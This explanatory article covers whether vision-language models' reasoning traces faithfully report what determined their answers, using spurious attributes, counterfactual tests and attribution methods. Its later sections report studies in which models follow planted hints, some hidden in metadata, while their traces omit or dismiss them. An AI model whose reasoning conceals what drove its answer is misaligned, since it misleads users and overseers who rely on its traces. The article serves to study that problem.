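# Whether multimodal models' chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful, and how annotators judge its reliance on spurious attributes

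## What does it mean for a multimodal model's reasoning to be faithful?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. One common task is visual question answering, in which a user supplies a picture and a question about it, often with a list of options, and the model returns an answer. Many VLMs first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought or the reasoning trace. For a photograph of a kitchen, a trace might list the objects on the table, compare their positions and end with the option that fits.

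People tend to read a model's reasoning trace as an account of how it reached its answer. The trace is faithful to the degree that it describes what determined the answer. A model generates its trace as it generates any other text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee that the trace will mention the features that determined the answer.

Models differ in how they learned to write reasoning traces. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, sort vision-language models into three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, were trained to follow requests and write steps if the prompt asks for them. Models such as LLaVA-CoT were also fine-tuned on example traces. Others, such as QVQ and Gemini 2.5, went through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The groups now overlap.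 According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers fine-tuned the "thinking" versions of that model on example traces and then applied reinforcement learning. Training also affects how early a model settles on an answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B settled on its correct answers after 1.30 reasoning steps on average, and the thinking version after 4.78. The steps that the instruction-tuned version writes after the second probably have little effect on its answer.

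### The man at the bus

A spurious attribute is a feature that often occurs with an answer but does not make it correct. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such correlations from a strong VLM's errors on everyday photographs. For example, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" even when the sun is visible, and ski poles lead it to call a walker a skier. Spurious attributes can still be relevant. An umbrella is evidence of rain, though not reliable evidence, so it is hard to say when a model is wrong to use such an attribute.

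We will use one example throughout, from the annotation materials for *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025). A man with a moustache stands by a bus, and the question is whether he is about to block people, get off, go sightseeing or board. The spurious attribute is the crowd, because people around a bus suggest boarding. One VLM's trace described the man in front of the entrance and others behind him walking towards the bus, and ended with the conclusion that he was about to board. We will assume that he is getting off.

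The model relied on the crowd if removing the crowd, and changing nothing else, would change its answer. This is a causal claim, so establishing it takes an experiment on the input. The trace mentions the people, but what it says about them could have had no effect on the answer.

### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

Correctness, visual grounding, plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Correctness is a property of the answer, and the other three are properties of the trace. A trace is visually grounded if its statements about the image agree with the image, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Each of the four properties can hold while the other three fail, as these invented responses to the bus question show.

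| What holds | Response | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "He is carrying a snorkel, so he is getting off." | There is no snorkel, the argument convinces nobody, and a preference for whichever option has the letter B produced the answer. |
| Visual grounding | "There is a bus. There are several people. He is going sightseeing." | The answer is wrong, the observations do not support it, and the order of the options produced it. |
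| Plausibility | "He has one foot on the step and a ticket in his hand, so he is about to board." | The foot and the ticket are inventions, the answer is wrong, and the crowd produced it. |
| Faithfulness | "Fifty people are queuing. Crowds always board, so he is boarding." | Only a few people are there, the answer is wrong, and any reader knows that crowds also get off buses. |

At least one real model seems to have this preference for B. Ye and colleagues noticed that more than 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse, the benchmark behind the bus example, were option B. When they shuffled the options, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 43.37% to 37.50%, which suggests that some of its correct answers had depended partly on the letter.

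As the last row shows, a trace can be faithful even if it is false. If a model misjudges the size of a crowd and bases its answer on that misjudgement, a trace that reports this is wrong about the picture but right about the computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes, for reasoning in general, between a trace that reflects what the model relied on and a trace that is valid. The opposite case is more troublesome in practice. A trace can describe the picture accurately, give sensible reasoning and reach the correct answer without mentioning what the model relied on, and nothing in the trace would look wrong.

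### Jacovi and Goldberg's warning

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion paper on text-only systems, is the usual reference for the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. In their worst case, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the program arrived at the prediction.

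They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should be kept out of any test of faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model, and would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing explanations with human-written reference answers has the same problem, because those answers reflect what the model ought to do, whereas a faithful explanation of a mistake should look mistaken.

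An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to what drove the outputs. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

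The rule still leaves some tasks to people. They can read a trace and report whether it mentions a crowd. They can also use a trace to predict what the model will do, and their predictions can be scored against its real output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list that kind of exercise among the existing tests. But nobody can tell from the text alone whether the crowd affected the answer, and annotation studies ask for something close to this. In the exercise that contained the bus example, annotators read the trace and had to say whether it relied on the spurious attribute or was affected by it, which is at least partly a question about causes.

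Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

### Four working definitions

If impressions cannot show whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers need something they can measure. They use four definitions of faithfulness, each based on an assumption that a critic can reject.

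Under the most common definition, a reasoning trace is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. An experimenter adds a cue, such as a note that a professor favours option D, keeps the cases in which the answer changes to D, and looks for the cue in the trace. A mention can mean acknowledgment, where the trace only has to name the cue, even to reject it, or stated reliance, where the trace must present the cue as a reason for the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues require stated reliance, so they count a trace as unfaithful if it dismisses the cue but the answer follows it. They prefer this definition because they think it makes the fewest assumptions.

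It does assume that a faithful trace would include the influence the experimenter has in mind. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, deny this. A trace compresses a distributed computation into a few sentences, so an omission may show only that the trace is incomplete. They sampled many traces for the same question and found that, with the small model gemma-3-4b, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. Their point is fair, but extra samples barely helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker, and a user who reads only one trace doesn't benefit from the other fifteen.

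A different definition requires the answer to depend causally on the trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which deals with robots that write out reasoning before they act, puts this formally. An observation *o* leads to a first reasoning step *z*₁, each step leads to the next, and the last step leads to the action *a*:

*p*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, *a* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) ⋯ *p*(*a* | *z*ₖ)

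*o* affects the action *a* only through the trace. In visual question answering, *o* is the image and question, and *a* is the answer. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the trace by cutting, corrupting or replacing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that an edited trace puts the model in an unusual situation, and that some hidden factor may drive both the trace and the answer.

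A trace can also omit a spurious attribute that influenced the answer, even when the answer depends entirely on the trace. For example, the crowd might lead the model to write "he is positioned to step in", and that sentence might then determine the answer without the trace ever mentioning the crowd.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) defines faithfulness in terms of prediction. A second model, the simulator, receives a question, the first model's trace and answer, and an altered version of the question. The trace counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts the first model's answer to the altered version. Comparing this prediction with that of a baseline simulator, which sees the first model's original answer but not its trace, shows whether the trace helped or misled. In the bus case, the simulator would have to predict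 the first model's answer for an empty street. A trace fails this test if it credits the crowd when the crowd made no difference, or leaves the crowd out when it mattered. Hase and Potts take no view on whether the model should have used the cue.

This approach assumes that a model behaves consistently from one input to the next. Balasubramanian and colleagues doubt this, because a model may hold inconsistent beliefs and still explain each answer faithfully. A related experiment shows why mismatches need careful interpretation. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked VLMs what share of an object's pixels must have a colour for the object to count as that colour, then had them name the colours of partly coloured drawings. GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60% of cases where the object has a familiar colour. In one trace it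 set the threshold at 50%, described the apple as predominantly white, and answered "red".

People also missed their stated thresholds. Those who gave a rule at the start set the threshold at about 60% on average but switched at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, so that people followed their rule but misjudged how much of the picture was coloured. The same explanation doesn't apply to the VLMs, because they could estimate the areas accurately.

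The remaining definition compares attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses Shapley values for this. To score an input token, the method hides various combinations of the other tokens and averages how much adding that token back changes the output's probability. It scores the tokens once for the answer and once for the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of scores agree. If the crowd contributes a lot to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, agreement drops. The method needs no specially edited inputs, but it assumes that the attribution scores are accurate.

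Parcalabescu and Frank argue that their measure and its rivals test self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful model must be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one may be too, since its answer and explanation could agree while coming from separate internal processes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained text-only models to do better on one faithfulness measure at a time and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to the others. Calling a trace "unfaithful" is therefore not very informative without naming the test.

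### What images add

A trace can repeat a cue that appears as a sentence in the prompt, but visual evidence must first be put into words, which involves choosing what to mention. "Others are walking towards the bus" picks one feature out of a photograph that also shows the man's posture, his gaze and his place in the frame. Some influences may have no ready description. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model cannot be expected to verbalise a feature it does not recognise, and a slightly thicker outline around one object could well be such a feature.

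The image can also influence the reasoning trace more than the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, found that images contributed significantly more when VLMs generated explanations than when they generated answers, and that the difference was largest for chains of thought. A model may therefore produce a trace full of visual detail even when its answer depends mostly on the wording of the question.

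An influence can also act before the model writes anything, while it is still processing the image. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked VLMs which of two objects was closer to the camera, using scenes in which the farther object sat lower in the frame, where nearer objects usually appear. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only 42.8% of the time, but a simple classifier applied to its internal representations of the two objects recovered the true order in 99.0% of the scenes. Strengthening that depth signal inside the model raised accuracy to 71.4%, which suggests that the model had the depth information but the position cue outweighed it.

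Familiarity can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined pictures of familiar things altered so that the correct count differs from the usual one. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the usual count, the correct count had been strongly readable at an intermediate layer before the usual count replaced it.

VLMs do not always decide on an answer before they reason. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found that four models could make single judgements about colour, number, position or shape without a reasoning trace, with average accuracies between 87.2% and 91.4%. On a question that combined such judgements (which side of a partly covered scene has more red circles?), average accuracy was 58.6% without a trace, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 75.5% with one. The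 correct answer to the combined question generally became available only as the reasoning went on. It is hard to say without testing whether the bus question is more like the simple judgements or the combined one.

A reader cannot tell from the wording of a trace which of these things happened. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports experiments in which a model lost access to the image partway through an answer. Removing access before the model had stated the attributes it needed reduced accuracy. Even when the text generated so far was identical, the answer's dependence on the image differed according to whether the model could access the image while processing the question.

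## How can we tell which features of the input determine the answer?

To judge whether a trace about the man at the bus is faithful, researchers first need evidence, from outside the trace, about whether the crowd affected the answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct evidence comes from counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ only in one attribute or cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues made theirs from 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. They added a hint, such as "According to me, the answer is (A)", that favoured the correct option in one version of a question and the wrong option in the other. They also marked an option with asterisks and swapped the order of the options. For cues in the image, they wrote the hint onto the picture, thickened the box around one object, or switched which object was on the left.

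The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy when the cue favours the correct answer minus its accuracy when the cue favours a wrong one. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, a small gap may be due to chance. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore apply McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the model got exactly one version right:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs the model answers correctly only with the favourable cue, and *b* is the number it answers correctly only with the unfavourable cue. If the cue has no effect, *a* and *b* should be about equal, and χ² will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

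Suppose a model answers 100 pairs as follows.

| | Right with unfavourable cue | Wrong with unfavourable cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with favourable cue** | 50 | 25 |
| **Wrong with favourable cue** | 10 | 15 |

Accuracy is 75% with the favourable cue and 60% with the unfavourable one, a gap of 15 points. χ² is 15² / 35, or about 6.4, and a value that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The same gap would be less convincing if answers flipped more often in both directions. With *a* = 40 and *b* = 25, for example, χ² is about 3.5.

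In ten of these pairs, the model was right only when the cue pushed it towards the wrong answer. Following the cue can't explain those pairs, so the cause is probably randomness in how the model generates text. If random flips are equally common in both directions, about ten of the 25 pairs in the opposite cell are random too. Balasubramanian and colleagues look for mentions of the cue in traces from that cell, so in our example they might fault roughly ten of the 25 traces for omitting a cue that had made no difference.

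Changing a hint in a prompt is easy, but removing a crowd from a photograph without disturbing the man's posture, the bus door or the light is harder. *VisualFLIP* (2026) addresses this by having a model plan each edit in advance. The plan includes a "freeze list" of content that should stay the same and explains why a smaller change would not be enough. These edits alter evidence that the question depends on, so the correct answer changes and the tested model's answer should change too. When an edit removes a spurious attribute instead, the correct answer stays the same, and a change in the tested model's answer is a sign that it relied on that attribute.

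Researchers also have to decide which features to edit. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) edits the visual concepts that the model cites in its own explanation. An image-editing model alters each concept, and the vision-language model answers the question again. A language model then judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation acknowledges it, and the concept scores 1 only if both are true. A later version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), tells the judge that an unchanged answer may be valid if enough unedited evidence still supports it. The procedure can reveal that an explanation cites a feature the model ignored, but it doesn't test features that the explanation leaves out.

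### Comparing different images

For many attributes, researchers have no pairs, only separate groups of images with and without the attribute. Two data sets of this kind are standard in work on image classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used both in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and built one of them, Waterbirds.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one photograph collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can label most training images correctly using only the background. A standard classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird type and background.

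The other data set, CelebA, is a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu and colleagues published in 2015. The task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. According to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Sagawa and colleagues' classifier had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 41.1%.

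To use these data sets with VLMs, Balasubramanian and colleagues put the images where the attribute points to the right answer in one group and the rest in another. Landbirds over water and blond men, for example, go into the unfavourable group. The accuracy gap is again the difference between the groups, but they replace McNemar's test with a z-test for two proportions:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

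Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *p* is the accuracy over both groups combined. If the 75% and 60% in our example came from two unrelated sets of 100 images, *z* would be about 2.3, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time. Unpaired groups usually need more images than paired ones to give an equally clear result.

The main problem is that the groups can differ in more than the attribute, and a bigger sample does not solve this. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) gave both tasks to VLMs that had no special training on them. The table shows one Qwen model's results on Waterbirds, next to the number of images of each type in the original training set.

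| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 96.03% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 64.02% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 94.58% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 81.35% |

The background appears to matter a good deal, although Hosseini and colleagues warn that VLMs may also err because the pasted images look unnatural. Their CelebA result is harder to interpret. Qwen2-VL agreed with the label for 81.70% of the men labelled "not blond" and 74.84% of the women. This gap could mean that the model associates women with blond hair, or the women labelled "not blond" may have had lighter hair than the men. In many of the photographs where the model disagreed with the label, the hair colour was ambiguous even to people.

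*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much photographs of men and women differ in features other than gender. A classifier given only a list of the objects detected in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 76.3% of the time on one benchmark, where chance was 50%. The researchers then altered the surroundings without affecting the person's apparent gender. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured gender bias of one VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on average, so some of what looked like a response to gender was a response to nearby objects.

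Hirota and colleagues made these changes with simple operations such as blurring and hue shifts, because generative editing tools can introduce biases. The same concern applies to counterfactual pairs. An editing model that removes the crowd at the bus might also brighten the street, and the two images would then differ in two ways.

### Finding cues in real photographs

The methods so far require researchers to know which attribute to test. To build SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues started from a model's mistakes and worked backwards to 124 attributes, which later served as the "gold" attributes in the annotation exercise with the man at the bus. They proceeded in five steps:

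1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept its 11,225 errors.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors were due to spurious correlations and which attributes were responsible. This left 1,717 cases. Human annotators then reviewed them, corrected the proposed attributes where necessary, and accepted 194.
3. For each accepted case, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence descriptions of a scene in which the correct answer would still hold. One description included the spurious attribute and the other did not.
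4. An image generator produced ten pictures from each description. People checked the pictures and rewrote descriptions that had produced unsuitable ones.
5. Three VLMs answered the question for all twenty pictures. A case stayed in the benchmark if at least one VLM was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the attribute.

Only the last step tests reliance on the attribute. Before that, the attribute is a guess, which the prompt encouraged GPT-4o to make by stating that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation". The two human annotators, both members of the research team, could judge whether the guess was plausible but could not see what had caused the error.

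The test is fairly lenient. With ten pictures per group, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model that is right half the time on both groups would show a difference that large by chance about 13% of the time, and a case passes if any one of three models shows it. If the models' errors were independent, about a third of cases would pass by chance. Since 64% passed, chance can't explain all of the passes, but it probably explains some.

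The generated pictures are not counterfactual pairs either, because each comes from a text description, and two pictures can differ in layout, lighting and people as well as in the attribute. Nobody removed the attribute from the original photograph. For the man at the bus, SpuriVerse therefore shows only that people found the crowd a plausible cause of GPT-4o's error, and that at least one of three models did worse on generated scenes containing a crowd. The model whose trace an annotator reads might not have relied on the crowd.

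SpurLens, from Hosseini and colleagues' paper of the same name, uses real photographs and needs no human labels. For a target object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes 32 cues, which are things that often appear near it, and further prompts filter out unsuitable ones. An object detector then scores every image by its highest confidence that a given cue is present. For each cue, SpurLens ranks the images by this score, takes the *K* highest and *K* lowest (*K* is 50 or 100), and asks the VLM in three wordings whether it sees a fire hydrant. It subtracts the share of "yes" answers among the low-scoring images from the share among the high-scoring ones, and reports the cue with the largest gap.

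When every image contains the object, the gap measures how much the cue helps the model recognise it. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. The gap can also be measured on images that don't contain the object, where it shows how much the cue increases false reports of it. In one set of such images, GPT-4o-mini falsely reported the object 5.2% of the time with the cue and 0.2% without it.

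An automatic detector makes mistakes, so Hosseini and colleagues had people label the cues for 20 randomly chosen pairs of object and cue, and recomputed the gaps. The human-based and automatic gaps correlated at *r* = 0.988, which is good evidence that detector errors do not distort the gaps much. The correlation does not show that the cues caused the gaps, because people labelled the same kind of uncontrolled photographs. For example, fire hydrants in street scenes may also be larger or less hidden than those in warehouses. The method can also find only cues that a detector can draw a box around, such as a crowd. The filters deliberately remove things like sunlight, and the method would probably miss a man's posture too.

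### What the wording gives away

A model may also rely on the question instead of the picture. If a question mentions a man standing by a bus, someone might guess without seeing the photograph that he is about to board. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping 540 images fixed and varying the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question to varying degrees, and the fourth was based on the image alone so that its wording would reveal as little as possible.

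All eleven VLMs did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. The image-only questions were also harder, so a model could lose accuracy on them even if it had never guessed from the wording of the original questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude rated the difficulty of the original questions at about 2.50 and the image-only ones at 4.07. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers generated for the image-only questions.

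Removing the image is a cleaner test because the question stays the same. Six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored 40–69% on the original questions with the image and 5–9% without it, so the text alone was rarely enough to produce a correct answer. The text could still influence the answer when the image is present, for example when the image is unclear. Measuring that influence would require a separate comparison that varies the wording while keeping the difficulty constant.

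### Scoring every part of the input

Token attribution scores every token, which here means every patch of the image and every word or word fragment of the question, so researchers don't have to choose an attribute in advance. For the bus photograph, high scores on the patches showing bystanders would suggest that the crowd influenced the answer.

Researchers check these scores by removing or restoring tokens. In the deletion test, they remove tokens from highest to lowest score and record the probability of the model's original response at each step. If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts with the tokens removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

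Reasoning traces complicate attribution, because an image patch can affect an early word in the trace, which affects a later word, which affects the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, handle this with a matrix *W* of direct contributions between tokens, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. The entries of *W*² add up the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, those of *W*³ through two, and so on. With a factor γ that weights paths by their length, the total is

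*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + … = (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In one of their examples, an important clue is an officer's cap. Counting only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. The model and its response were the same each time, so the three rankings cannot all be faithful.

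Their method beat seven earlier ones on six benchmarks. On MMStar, when ranking image and text tokens together, it scored 0.581 for insertion and 0.180 for deletion, against 0.554 and 0.204 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods tended to rank text above images. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of the earlier methods included option letters, punctuation and words from the question in their top ten tokens, but no part of the image.

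An attribution can look convincing and still be unfaithful. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some methods produce coherent, plausible heat maps even after researchers replace a model's learned parameters with random ones. Such a map may outline the bystanders because they are visually distinct, whether or not they affected the model's answer.

There is also no ground truth to check attributions against, because producing it would require an accurate interpretation of the model, as *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) points out. Researchers use deletion and insertion tests instead, but they have to replace what they remove with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement, for example whether it is noise or a plausible filling. The tests also use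 different definitions of faithfulness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One measures how far the prediction falls without the top features, and another measures how well it is preserved with only those features.

Yuan and colleagues' main tests attribute the whole response, including the trace, so a high score for a feature doesn't show that the answer relied on it. The bystanders could score highly because they led the model to write about people walking towards the bus, even if those words had no effect on the answer. To study reliance, researchers would need to attribute the answer separately, which the method allows, and then confirm the result by editing the picture.

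### From a data set to a single trace

A significant accuracy gap shows that a model relies on an attribute in general, but not that the attribute determined the answer in a particular case. The model might rely on the crowd when the man is far away and ignore it when his posture is clear. Because accuracy is averaged over questions, the gap may also be zero even though a cue changes many answers, for example if the cue helps on half the questions and hurts on the other half.

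Asking the question once with the attribute and once without is not enough to test a single case, because a model's answer can change even when the picture doesn't. SpuriVerse contains only photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong, but when Yang and colleagues later gave GPT-4o the same 124 questions with the same prompt and unedited photographs, it answered 19 correctly.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed an instance-level test for text-only models. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%.

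One trial of each version would have missed the pattern almost half the time, since the chance of the model picking the woman in both was only 0.74 × 0.70, or about 52%. It could also have suggested a gender effect where none existed. If gender had no effect and the model chose the younger candidate with 74% probability in both versions, the two trials would still pick candidates of different ages about 38% of the time.

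Matton and colleagues therefore compare distributions of answers. They define the effect of a concept *C* on a question *x* as

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over *c*′ of *D*_KL( P(*Y* | *x* with *C* changed to *c*′) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*) )

where *Y* is the model's answer and each *c*′ is an alternative value of the concept. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the gender swap it comes to about 0.42.

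Sampling every version of every question many times takes a lot of compute. Matton and colleagues use fewer samples by pooling information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a data set. This makes the estimates more stable, but each one then depends partly on how the model behaves on other questions. If the crowd matters in most photographs but not in this one, pooling will tend to overstate its effect here.

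For the man at the bus, an instance-level test would need the original photograph and a version without the bystanders, preferably several in case one edit changes something else. Control edits that remove something irrelevant of similar size, such as a row of parked bicycles, would also help. The model would then have to answer many times for each picture, with the same prompt and settings.

Even this would not show what determined the answer in each run. Suppose the model answers "board" in 80 of 100 runs with the crowd and in 30 of 100 without it. At most 30 of those 80 answers would have been the same without the crowd, so the crowd made the difference in at least 50. We can't tell from these figures which runs those were, and an annotator reads the trace from only one run.

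## Do models mention the cues that change their answers?

Researchers first asked this question about text-only models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models often picked that position when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

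Later work found that acknowledgment rates varied much more widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged them at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, hid a wrong answer in the metadata around questions that each model could answer unaided. All 11 models chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. The share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 for GPT-5.5, a much newer model than those in the original studies. Models that followed the hint more often were not reliably more or less likely to mention it.

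### Cues in the question and cues in the picture

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to VLMs, using the 100 depth questions and the cues that caused their accuracy gaps. Each text cue has a rough visual counterpart, such as a thicker box in place of asterisks. Six of the twelve models were instruction-tuned, two were fine-tuned on example reasoning traces, and four (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) were trained with reinforcement learning.

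For each cue with a significant accuracy gap, GPT-4.1 assigned one of three labels to each trace from the question pairs that the tested model got right only with the favourable cue. "Unmentioned" means that the trace never brings up the cue. "Relied" means that the model gave its answer at least partly because of the cue. The prompt defines "discarded" as a case where the model mentions the cue but "would have given the same answer without it anyway".

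GPT-4.1 saw only the trace, which can't show what the model would have answered without the cue, so the label is better read as a description of how the trace presents the cue. In these pairs the answer changed with the cue, so a trace that dismisses the cue is misleading unless the change was random.

The four reinforcement-learning models mentioned relying on a cue far more often than the other eight, whose rate was effectively zero no matter how large the accuracy gap was. The four did so less often for cues in the image than for cues in the text. Within each medium, they mentioned hints more often than subtler markings, and they hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or which side an object was on. A hint in the image is about as explicit as a hint in the question, so the medium seems to matter as well as the content.

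Models also stated reliance on the cue more often when it pointed to the wrong answer. Young describes a larger gap in text-only research by Cornish and Rogers, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the other evidence, and the model's reasoning addresses the conflict. If so, reliance on a cue will be hardest to detect when the answer is correct and people have little reason to check for it.

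In some runs, the prompt made the cue obvious by including 25 worked examples in which it always favoured the right answer. With these examples, the models stated their reliance on the cue about as often as with neutral examples or no examples.

The comparison between kinds of training is less reliable, because the models also differ in size and developer. The researchers also read different kinds of text from different models. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's trace, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write out its reasoning as part of its answer. This difference could matter a great deal, because in Young's text-only experiments, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

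Dhoot and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing successive training stages of one text-only model, OLMo 3. The model followed hints most often after fine-tuning on examples, but its traces also acknowledged them at the highest rate at that stage. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others, made it follow hints less often, but when it did follow them, its traces were less likely to acknowledge them. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following further, but the acknowledgment rate did not return to its earlier level. The high rates for QVQ, Gemini and o4-mini may therefore have a cause other than reinforcement learning.

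### Do models mention the cues that seem reasonable?

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. A hint looks like a legitimate source of information, but the thickness of a box does not. They support this with results on Waterbirds, where the spurious attribute is the background, and CelebA, where it is gender. The table gives their results for five of the twelve models.

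| Model | Waterbirds: accuracy gap | Waterbirds: stated reliance | CelebA: accuracy gap | CelebA: stated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32 points | 76% | 3 points | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 59 points | 94% | 7 points | 0% |
| VLM-R1 | 64 points | 83% | −4 points | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 34 points | 88% | 8 points | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 points | 70% | 5 points | 0% |

The difference between kinds of training disappeared on Waterbirds. LLaVA-CoT almost never stated that it relied on the cues in the depth questions, but it stated such reliance in 94% of its Waterbirds traces. A general inability to report reliance therefore doesn't explain why the eight models didn't mention hints and boxes.

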